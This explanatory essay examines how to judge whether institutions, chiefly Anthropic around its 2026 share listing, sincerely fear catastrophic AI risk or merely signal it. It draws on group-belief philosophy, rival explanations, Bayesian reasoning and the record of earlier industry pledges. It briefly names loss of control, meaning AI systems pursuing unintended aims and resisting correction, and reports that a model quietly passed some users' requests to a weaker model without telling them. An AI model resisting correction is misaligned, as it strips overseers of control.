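# Telling sincere institutional concern about AI risk from reputational signaling

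## What it means for an institution to be concerned about AI risk

Many companies, governments and professional bodies now say that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Some make sacrifices to act on that view, while others mainly benefit from stating it. A reputation for caution can attract customers, staff and investors, and can persuade a legislature to regulate lightly. An institution is sincerely concerned if it accepts that a risk is real and shows that it is ready to give something up to reduce it. It is engaging in reputational signaling if it endorses the concern because being seen to hold it brings benefits. An institution can do both at once, and outsiders who must decide how far to trust it, such as a regulator offered a voluntary pledge or a researcher with a job offer, usually have to judge from incomplete evidence.

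Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude AI models, illustrates how hard it is to say what it means for an institution to be concerned about AI risk. In October 2026 it published the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. In it, the company warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or a collapse without recovery. The company also acknowledged that its success depends in large part on building the best frontier models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read its core business plan as recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to build more capable ones. Anthropic is warning about a technology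 that it is developing about as fast as anyone. Some readers conclude that the warning is insincere, others that the company is reckless, and others that it thinks a careful developer should be at the front of a race that will happen anyway. All of them assume something about what the company believes, and it is not obvious what it means for a company to believe something.

### Which risks institutions endorse, and in what form

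"AI risk" covers several dangers, and an institution may accept one and dismiss another. The catastrophic risks that institutions name most often are misuse (people using AI to develop biological weapons or attack computer systems), loss of control (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend, and resisting correction) and extreme concentration of power. A ministry's funding for work on AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, does not show whether the ministry is also concerned about loss of control.

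The endorsements also take different forms. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence open letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That November, at a summit in England, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged the possibility of catastrophic harm from AI in the Bletchley Declaration. Several developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Some also propose laws. In a June policy paper, Anthropic (2026) suggested that the largest developers should have to test their models for defined catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency. Securities filings are another form, because US law requires a company selling shares to disclose what could go wrong.

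Who is speaking matters in each case. An open letter carries the names of individuals, who may or may not speak for their employers. Diplomats negotiate a declaration until every government can accept the text. Lawyers work on a prospectus. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) named the law firms handling the Anthropic and OpenAI listings and raised the question of how they would word this risk. Anthropic's sentence began "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Read strictly, that sentence reports that some people are worried but leaves open whether the company is.

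### What it is for a group to believe something

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, most philosophers who work on the subject resist the view that groups have no beliefs and that "the central bank believes rates should stay low" is a figure of speech. One reason is that courts and the public hold organizations responsible for what they do, which seems to presuppose that organizations literally have intentions. Another is that attributing beliefs to organizations helps people predict and explain what those organizations do.

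On the simplest account, which philosophers call summative, a group believes something if all or most of its members do. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has argued that the members' belief is neither sufficient nor necessary for the group's. Suppose every member of a philosophy department privately thinks that eating meat is wrong, but each keeps quiet for fear of how the others would react. Few people would say that the department holds this view. Now suppose a group of politicians votes for a ban that none of them personally favors, because their voters demand it. People would judge the group's position by the vote. An AI company could resemble the philosophy department if its employees were privately frightened of AI but their fear never affected the company's decisions.

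Gilbert instead explains group belief by joint commitment. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) uses a version in which a group believes a proposition when its members have each openly expressed willingness to accept it jointly with the others, and this is common knowledge among them. Accepting is weaker than believing. A department may agree to treat one applicant as the most qualified, argue for her with the administration and recruit her, while each member privately thinks only that she is the applicant the administration is most likely to approve. On Gilbert's account, the department believes she is the most qualified. The account suits official positions well, since organizations defend and act on positions that few of their members would have chosen alone.

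The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that Gilbert's joint-commitment account cannot accommodate lying. Her example, in *Group belief* (Oxford University Press, 2014), is a lightly fictionalized Philip Morris. Every director of the tobacco company knows that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer. Because of the money at stake, they jointly accept the opposite as the official position and put it in the company's advertising. On the joint-commitment account, the company now believes its own advertisements, so it is not lying. Lackey takes this to be decisive against the account. It is certainly a serious problem for anyone assessing AI companies, because a board that adopted the position "AI could be catastrophic" purely for the sake of the brand would satisfy Gilbert's conditions just as well as a board of frightened people.

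On Lackey's own account, what a group believes depends on its "operative members", roughly the people with a real say over the matter. As Hyska (2023) summarizes it in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, a group believes something when a significant percentage of its operative members do and their reasons, taken together, are not incoherent. A group lies when it asserts something it does not believe and intends to deceive. Hyska points out that a group can therefore be wrong about its own beliefs. In her example, a drug company's spokesperson gets an unexpected question at a press conference and answers with a guess that the company thinks its pill is safe even when crushed. Most of the board have seen confidential tests and believe the crushed pill is unsafe. If each director also thinks the others have not seen the tests, the company may not realize that it has said something it does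 not believe. Similarly, an AI company's press office could describe a risk as manageable while most of the senior researchers privately disagree, each thinking that no one else does. The statement would misrepresent the company's view even though nobody intended to deceive.

Christian List and Philip Pettit look instead at the premises on which an organization bases its decisions. They start from a puzzle about voting called the discursive dilemma. In one of Pettit's examples, which Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) retells, three employees consider giving up some pay to fund a workplace safety measure. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

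| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three vote on the conclusion, they all reject the sacrifice. If they vote on each premise and follow the logic, they make a sacrifice that none of them supports. The reverse can also happen. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) describes three judges who must order a retrial if there was either inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge finds only inadmissible evidence, another finds only a forced confession, and the third finds neither. Two of the three therefore want a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground for it. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* summarizes List and Pettit's 2011 work as concluding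 that a group can endorse things its members do not, simply by following a procedure it adopted beforehand. Such a group's beliefs depend on the premises it reasons from, so counting the members who hold a belief may give the wrong answer about whether the group holds it.

Lackey's objection also applies to this account, because directors can vote strategically on premises as easily as on press releases. The debate remains open. The philosopher Shokri criticizes the majority, joint-acceptance and operative-member accounts, and proposes that for a group to believe a claim, most members must believe it in light of considerations specific to the group, and must believe that most of the others do too.

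An outsider can judge an institution's sincerity without settling the philosophical questions about institutional concern. The most useful things to find out are what the people with power over a decision think about the risk, and whether the risk was one of their reasons for the decision. Both can leave traces, such as a postponed release or a shifted budget. The outsider has to test the official position against such evidence, since a sincere institution and an insincere one may publish the same words.

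### How the accounts come apart inside one company

Anthropic again serves as the example, because so many of its people have spoken publicly.

It is hard to establish what most of Anthropic's staff believe about catastrophe. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed the staff and found that 91% expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. That is a belief about capability, and a person can hold it without worrying about catastrophe. What most of the staff believed in 2021 is also a poor guide to the majority view now, because the workforce has changed. Most early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, but the company now has more than 5,000 people, and former employees told her that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture.

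The leaders' view is much clearer. Nolan reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In January 2026 Amodei also published a 38-page essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarized as a warning of civilization-level damage. If the test is what the operative members believe, these statements matter a lot, because by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely.

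The founders' joint position is more measured. In their letter to prospective shareholders, quoted in Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), they say the company exists in large part to help the world "realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic would slow development only if the whole industry did. If he is right, the company may well base its decisions on the premise that the risk is serious, but it combines this with a premise about competitors, and together they lead to a different decision from the one the first would support alone.

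The statement "Anthropic believes AI could be catastrophic" is therefore well supported if it refers to the company's leaders and unproven if it refers to its staff. It is incomplete as a description of how the company makes decisions.

### Belief, priority and adequacy

People who argue about an institution's sincerity often conflate three questions: whether it believes the risk is real, whether it ranks the risk above its other aims when they conflict, and whether its response is adequate to the danger.

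A public exchange in September 2026 shows why the sincerity of a company's concern should be judged separately from the adequacy of its safety work. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Coxon called the safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not fake. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He estimated the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He thought the company was "trying its best", but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human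 ability, and was not clearly on track to get one.

The two men agree that people inside the company believe in the risk and that the response falls short. But Coxon thinks competition takes precedence over caution when the two conflict, while Hubinger thinks the company is doing what it can. Someone who heard only that a researcher had quit in protest might have taken it as evidence that the concern was a pretense, which neither man said.

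The priority a company gives safety is relative to its other aims. It may put safety ahead of next quarter's revenue but behind staying at the frontier, so the informative cases are those in which two aims conflicted and the company had to choose. The adequacy of its response depends partly on how hard the problem is, which no institution controls. A sincere developer can fail because nobody knows how to do the task, while an indifferent one can perform well because, for example, its insurer insists on outside testing. A poor response is therefore only weak evidence of disbelief, and sincerity is little comfort to those who bear the risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. That view is compatible with believing that Anthropic's founders are sincere about their fears.

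Sincere concern, as defined above, requires belief and at least some priority. It does not require adequacy.

### Cheap talk, decoupling and safety-washing

In game theory, cheap talk is a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. "We take these risks extremely seriously" is a standard example. A worried company and an indifferent one can both publish that sentence freely, so a listener learns very little from it alone, even if it is true. The State of AI, an industry website, argues that existential risk was an unusually easy subject for Anthropic to raise for five years, because naming the danger set its product apart, whereas a prospectus carries legal liability. Liability does discourage companies from leaving risks out of a prospectus, but they seldom invite a lawsuit by listing a risk they privately doubt.

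Decoupling happens when an organization publicly adopts a policy without changing its daily practice. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations adopt the formal structures expected of a respectable body, then keep those structures separate from the actual work so that the work can continue undisturbed. Suppose a developer announces that its safety committee reviews every new model, but sets the release date weeks before the committee meets. The committee's members may be entirely sincere, but their review has no effect on when the model ships.

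Safety-washing means presenting an institution as more careful about AI risk than its conduct warrants. The term comes from "greenwashing", whose classic example is a hotel that asks guests to reuse towels for the sake of the planet and also saves money on laundry. An AI company might feature its safety team in recruitment videos but give it no power to delay a launch, or it might say "safety" and mean only that its chatbot avoids rude answers. Decoupling can lead to safety-washing without anyone planning it. The committee in the example above began as an ordinary internal failure, but it becomes safety-washing when the company cites it to a regulator as proof of caution.

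## List the rival explanations and what each predicts

Sincere concern and reputational signaling each take several forms, which lead to different conduct. An outsider should write down the candidate explanations before looking at the evidence. Otherwise they can easily read each new fact as support for what they already suspected.

### Five explanations

The simplest explanation is unconditional concern. The institution thinks the risk is real and will accept losses to reduce it, whatever its competitors do. This explanation predicts that a developer would hold back a model it considered unsafe even if a rival then took its customers.

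An institution with conditional concern also thinks the risk is real, but will make large sacrifices only if its rivals do. It may reason that slowing down alone would hand the lead to someone less careful and leave the world no safer.

Alternatively, the institution may mainly want a good reputation with customers, staff and investors.

It may also want rules that burden its competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when a company bends regulation to its own advantage. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described the alliances behind such rules as "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South backed bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained from the same bans because legal shops had to close. The Baptists were sincere and may have been right, so showing that a company profits from a rule does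 not refute the case for it. A large AI company can also include both groups, with researchers who want a testing law because they are frightened and executives who want it because they expect smaller firms to struggle with it.

The last explanation is hype, meaning that the institution warns about AI risk to make its product look powerful. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and presents them as dangers. He was describing outside critics, but people now make a similar complaint about companies' own warnings.

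Reputation, capture and hype are all forms of reputational signaling, and governments and professional bodies have their own versions. A ministry may endorse concern about AI risk to gain standing abroad, and a professional association may do so to win auditing work for its members.

### Who holds each view, and how the companies reply

The leaders of AI companies mostly describe something like conditional concern. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers improve their models more slowly. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. But limiting the speed of progress would require other companies in democratic countries to join, and some forms of coordination would need government support because they are legally difficult. A further step depends on authoritarian governments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's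 chief executive, called the competition a bad thing and a "race dynamic in the fog of war", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

Amodei has also made a promise that sounds unconditional. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and "will not bend to either business nor political pressure". The two positions conflict if a rival is about to overtake Anthropic and the safety of Anthropic's next model is in doubt.

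Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, favors the reputational explanation. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, the institute reported her as saying that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. In her account, marketing explains why the company adopted the policy and also why it later weakened the policy. She may be right, but her explanation is hard to test unless someone says in advance when safety will stop being good for business.

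*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analyzed 75 safety documents from three companies that make chatbots. It found that the documents spread responsibility across companies, users and governments without making clear who is accountable, and present the companies as responsible stewards while limiting outside oversight. This is evidence about the effect of the language, and a company that was truly afraid of AI might write much the same documents.

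In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He writes that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic's theory of how it improves the industry therefore relies on its competitors caring about their reputations. So when a competitor copies a safety practice, outsiders learn little about whether that competitor is worried about AI risk.

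The capture accusation has come from the US government, among others. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's "AI and Crypto Czar", wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". 404 Media reported that he was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called AI "a real and mysterious creature". Later that month Amodei (2025) replied to critics of the company's policy positions in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that Anthropic had supported a California law that exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and had itself proposed an early version of the exemption. He also said that harming startups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers.

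The exemption is good evidence that Anthropic was not trying to crush startups with that law. It is weaker evidence against regulatory capture in general, because a company can also gain from a mild law that heads off a stricter one. Lansing (2026) notes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic had publicly opposed a stronger California bill.

As for hype, Quartz observed that Amodei's January essay on the dangers of AI also reads as "a positioning statement". The blogger Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects this explanation along with two others: capture, and the idea that talk of extinction is meant to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism. He gives three arguments:

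- Experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control.
- The companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry.
- As corporate plots, the warnings would be incredibly dumb.

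The survey shows that the companies did not invent the fear, but an insincere company can repeat a claim that independent experts believe. The leaders' early warnings are stronger evidence, because they had no product to sell at the time. Amodei, for example, was working on AI risks by 2016, years before Anthropic existed. But these warnings are evidence of what the founders believed then, and a founder's priorities can change as a company grows. The strength of the third argument depends on the audience, because a warning of extinction may put off some customers and invite regulation, but it may also impress investors.

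### The race argument

If Anthropic's leaders are afraid of AI, why do they build it? Their answer appears in the constitution that the company wrote for its Claude models. In a passage that Lansing quotes, the company calls its position "a calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. Other developers can make the same argument. It has five steps:

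1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not this company does.
2. How dangerous the AI is depends on how its developers build it.
3. This company will be more careful than whoever would take its place.
4. From the frontier, it can also make other developers more careful, through its research, its hiring and its influence on legislation.
5. These benefits outweigh the harm it does by speeding up the race.

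If all five hold, the company lowers the overall risk by taking part, and its warnings do not contradict its products. Amodei acknowledges a difficulty with the last step: a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead, and that it would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

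A company interested only in money could give the same argument and build the same models, so the argument helps an outsider only if some conduct would count against it.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is unsure whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because others would do it worse. But he argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that anyone who does so must "do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*". If a company regrets that others would build dangerous AI anyway, then, it should be trying to change that. Soares complains that Amodei changed the subject when an interviewer asked him in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei's proposals for coordination count in his favor, but he also calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and such statements from the head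 of a leading company make a pause slightly less feasible.

Opposing a workable agreement to slow down would be much stronger evidence against the argument. A company that says "we will slow down if you do" may want everybody to slow down, or it may most want its rivals to slow down while it carries on. Only a company that wants everybody to slow down has good reason to welcome inspectors, so Anthropic's offer to host outside evaluators is relevant. The political communication scholar Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for these evaluators, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's November essay partly answers this objection by including embedded evaluators in an outline for legislation.

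The second and third steps assume that careful work is enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks the company's approach looks good if the problems are difficult but its methods can solve them, and that otherwise things look grim for everyone. A record of accidents like those of less careful rivals would count against the third step. Amodei himself says that less severe incidents similar to OpenAI's break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

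The fifth step is weakest when the company is already ahead. The argument gives a careful developer a reason to keep up but much less reason to pull away, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that Anthropic is currently winning. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, has proposed testing the leader by whether it gives everyone else access to its best model but doesn't use that model to develop frontier AI itself. In June 2026 Anthropic was instead restricting other people's use. According to Fortune (2026), its Fable 5 model passed requests from people developing their own frontier AI to a weaker model, and at first Anthropic didn't tell them. Howard said that if the leader met his test, the frontier by definition could not advance, but that holds only until another developer uses the model to overtake the leader. Still, a leader would be much easier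 to believe if it limited its own use as strictly as its customers'.

Karpf also suggests a simpler test. He notes that Amodei is very concerned, but not concerned enough to delay the sale of Anthropic's shares. This is evidence against unconditional concern, but hardly against the race argument, since a company that thinks it must stay at the frontier needs money to do so.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

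On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, combined several of these accusations in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". It accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

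*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports three more specific charges from the organizers: that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. A month earlier, safety advocates had objected that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company had promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

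The signers include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians, and the law professors Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig. Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, founder of a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People who disagree this much are unlikely to explain Anthropic's behavior the same way. Soares, another signer, thinks the danger is real and the company is failing to act on its own beliefs, while an accelerationist is more likely to think the company exaggerates the danger. So their agreement is poor evidence about why Anthropic issues its warnings. Most of them also risked little by signing, and a few, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, help run AI companies, so an outsider should consider their motives too.

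Constantin reported that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said the signers are united by alarm at any developer that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Such a developer would fit a sixth explanation, self-serving belief, in which leaders mean what they say but their interests have shaped what they believe. NPR reports that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has a stake worth more than $20 billion, and that its 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares. Self-serving belief looks just like conditional concern in any one decision, but the difference should show over many. A self-serving company's close calls will nearly always favor growth, while an unbiased company's will sometimes go against its commercial interests.

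Anthropic's side of the argument comes mainly from Amodei, who that month denied that the company's strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, had already defended the leaked bill in October. He said it put the company's published proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices, and left out some measures the company wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that people circulate a bill to show what they are asking for, so the omissions were a bad sign.

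The first charge and Amodei's answer to it can both be true. From outside, conditional concern would look like a company that wants a law limiting everyone's use of self-improving AI but exploits the technology as fast as it can until such a law exists.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the conduct to expect if each explanation were the whole truth.

| Explanation | Budgets | Lobbying | Secrecy | Conduct when no one is watching |
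|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional concern | Safety spending grows with the danger, even in a bad year | Supports strict rules, including ones that cost it more than its rivals | Publishes bad results about its own models; withholds details that would help attackers | Same precautions as in public |
| Conditional concern | Real safety spending, but spending on capabilities keeps pace with rivals | Wants strict rules and inspections for everyone; resists rules that bind it alone | Shares safety methods; guards whatever would speed rivals up | Keeps its precautions until a rival pulls ahead |
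| Reputation | Favors safety work that outsiders will notice | Endorses popular principles; quietly opposes costly details | Hides incidents and embarrassing test results | Precautions lapse |
| Capture | Spends on lawyers and compliance more than on research | Wants rules that it already meets and competitors do not | Hides its part in drafting the rules | Does what the rules require and no more |
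| Hype | Spends on impressive demonstrations | Talks about danger in general; opposes anything that delays sales | Publicizes frightening abilities; hides ordinary failures | Treats the model like any other software |

Lobbying for industry-wide rules is hard to interpret, because both conditional concern and capture predict it. If the proposed rules are stricter than what the company already does, conditional concern is the more likely explanation, because a company seeking an advantage has little reason to ask for a rule that would force it to change.

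Secrecy is also ambiguous evidence, since even a sincere developer has reasons to keep some things secret. Anthropic could have concealed Fable 5's restrictions to make them harder to evade, or to avoid customer complaints. It made them visible after researchers criticized it, as either a company that listens to criticism or one that protects its image might do. Secrecy about criticism is harder to justify on safety grounds. *What could be more topical on the EAF* reports that Anthropic's severance agreements included concealed non-disparagement clauses, and that the company backed off only after the public criticized OpenAI for a similar practice.

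How an institution behaves when no one is watching is the best evidence for telling the explanations apart, but outsiders rarely see it. They mostly depend on leaks, lawsuits and former employees, which are more likely to reveal bad conduct than good.

### How much a piece of evidence should count

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a belief in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 3 to 1 that an institution is sincere mean that sincerity is three times as probable as signaling, or 75% likely if those are the only two possibilities. The rule is:

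odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the institution is sincere, divided by its probability if the institution is only signaling. A ratio of 10 is strong evidence of sincerity, 1/10 is equally strong evidence against it, and 1 is no evidence either way.

Suppose that 95% of sincere developers would sign a popular safety pledge, and that 90% of insincere ones would too:

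The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so even odds become 1.06 to 1 and the probability of sincerity rises from 50% to about 51%.

The percentages are invented, but any popular pledge that requires little of its signers will give a similar result, because nearly everyone signs it, sincere or not. Refusing to sign is more informative. With the same numbers, 5% of sincere developers and 10% of insincere ones would refuse, so a refusal halves the odds of sincerity and lowers its probability from 50% to about 33%. This inference changes if the developer refused because it found the pledge too weak, since a sincere developer is more likely to refuse for that reason.

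When there are more than two explanations, the strength of a piece of evidence depends on which two you compare. If a company asks for a law that requires every large developer to test its models, that is good evidence of conditional concern rather than hype, since a company interested only in hype would not want the delay. But if the company already runs the tests, its request barely helps distinguish conditional concern from capture.

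## Start from how earlier industries kept their safety pledges

Bayes' rule requires a starting estimate, made before looking closely at the institution. A good one is the base rate, meaning how often institutions kept similar pledges in the past. AI developers have made safety pledges for only a few years, but other industries and governments have made them for decades, and researchers have followed some of those pledges long enough to see whether they were kept.

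Some researchers counted how many institutions did what they had announced. Others compared institutions that made a pledge with similar ones that did not. An outsider needs both kinds of study, because a company can keep a pledge by doing what it would have done anyway.

### How often companies did what they announced

The most useful count comes from Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025). *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* traced 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. It used the companies' own reports to CDP, an organization that collects environmental disclosures, and included only targets that ran for more than three years. Of these companies, 633 (61%) met their target, 88 (8.5%) missed it, and 320 (31%) stopped mentioning it and never disclosed the result. Finnair was one of the 320. According to Columbia News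 Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), when 2020 arrived, the airline's financial statements did not mention its old target, and it had set new ones for 2025 and 2045.

The base rate depends on how one counts the 320 companies whose targets disappeared. Some had moved on to a more ambitious target with a later date, while others had probably seen that they were going to fail. Jiang and colleagues could use other disclosures to work out the results for those with absolute emissions targets, and 63% of them would have missed. About 72% of the 1,041 companies reached their target if that share holds for all 320, and 61% did if every disappearance counts as a failure.

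Either figure is better than a cynic would expect. But the companies chose their own targets, and the pandemic reduced many companies' emissions in 2020, which may have helped some that were behind meet their targets.

The same study also shows that companies faced few consequences for breaking a pledge. After announcing a target, they received better environmental ratings and more favorable media coverage. After missing one, they saw no significant change in their ratings, coverage or share price. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. The press covered three failures, all at companies that had admitted them. Shares in two of the three, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, then did 4% and 6% worse than expected over about two weeks. Two companies are too few to prove anything, but the pattern suggests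 that people who check pledges can easily punish companies that admit failure while overlooking those that don't mention it.

Companies have a worse record on share buybacks. In a buyback, a company returns cash to shareholders by purchasing its own shares, and investors tend to take the announcement as a sign that managers are not wasting money. The plan names a number of shares but no date. In *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, Westphal and Zajac (2001) followed 412 large and medium-sized US companies, which adopted 544 such plans between September 1986 and December 1990. Under their earlier plans, these companies had on average bought only about 43% of the shares they had announced. Westphal and Zajac had already found something similar in executive pay. Many companies had adopted incentive plans meant to tie the chief executive's pay to the company's performance, but 54% of the plans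 never granted any shares.

A buyback plan permits purchases without requiring them, and a company may have good reason to stop, so an unfinished buyback isn't necessarily deceptive. The finance professor David Ikenberry, quoted in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises*, found that only a handful of companies announce buybacks they never mean to carry out. That is consistent with many companies not finishing their buybacks, if most buy at least some shares.

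Westphal and Zajac's more useful result is that the more power a chief executive had over the board, the fewer shares the company bought after announcing its plan. They measured that power by how long the executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined since the executive took over, whether the executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Companies also bought less if they shared directors with other companies that had left their plans unfinished, which suggests that executives learn from one another that an announcement can be enough.

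Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, found that early adopters of incentive plans were more likely to actually use them, while later adopters more often adopted them for respectability. If AI developers behave similarly, the first to publish a new kind of safety commitment gives better evidence of concern than the tenth.

### Whether the pledge changed their conduct

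In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By the end of the decade most Americans had an unfavorable opinion of the chemical industry. Its trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with a program called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce pollution but didn't specify by how much, and each company assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the late 1990s the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

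King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program worked. They had unusually good data because US law had required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies over ten years. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted thousands of times more than a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then they predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

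The companies that joined were already dirtier than their peers, and they improved no faster than the companies that stayed out. They improved more slowly in the simpler statistical models, but that difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The safe conclusion is that membership had no measurable benefit. Members may also have looked worse because they reported their emissions more honestly.

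Without the comparison with nonmembers, Responsible Care would have looked like a success. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, and any member could have cited its own share of that fall as proof that it kept its pledge. An AI developer whose models become safer after it signs a commitment could make the same claim. To judge that claim, an outsider needs to know how much safer the models of developers that did not sign became.

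The study is also relevant to which companies sign. A company with a poor record has the most to gain from joining a program that makes it look like everyone else. Unless a program can exclude such companies, it attracts them, a problem economists call adverse selection.

Governments have a similar record with human rights treaties. Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, examined genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation in 166 countries over nearly forty years. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better ratings than those that had not. But once she controlled for wealth, war, democracy and other influences, no treaty was reliably associated with better conduct, and several seemed to be associated with worse. She argues that a treaty both binds a government and lets it express a position. When nobody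 checks compliance, governments are "rewarded for positions rather than effects", and ratifying can even relieve the pressure for difficult reforms. Full democracies, however, seemed to behave better after ratifying.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, reached a similar result with 153 countries between 1976 and 1999. They scored each government every year on a five-point scale of murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. Countries that had ratified more of the six main United Nations treaties were somewhat more repressive, although this effect was no longer significant once they controlled for the year. Countries whose citizens belonged to more international nongovernmental organizations tended to be less repressive.

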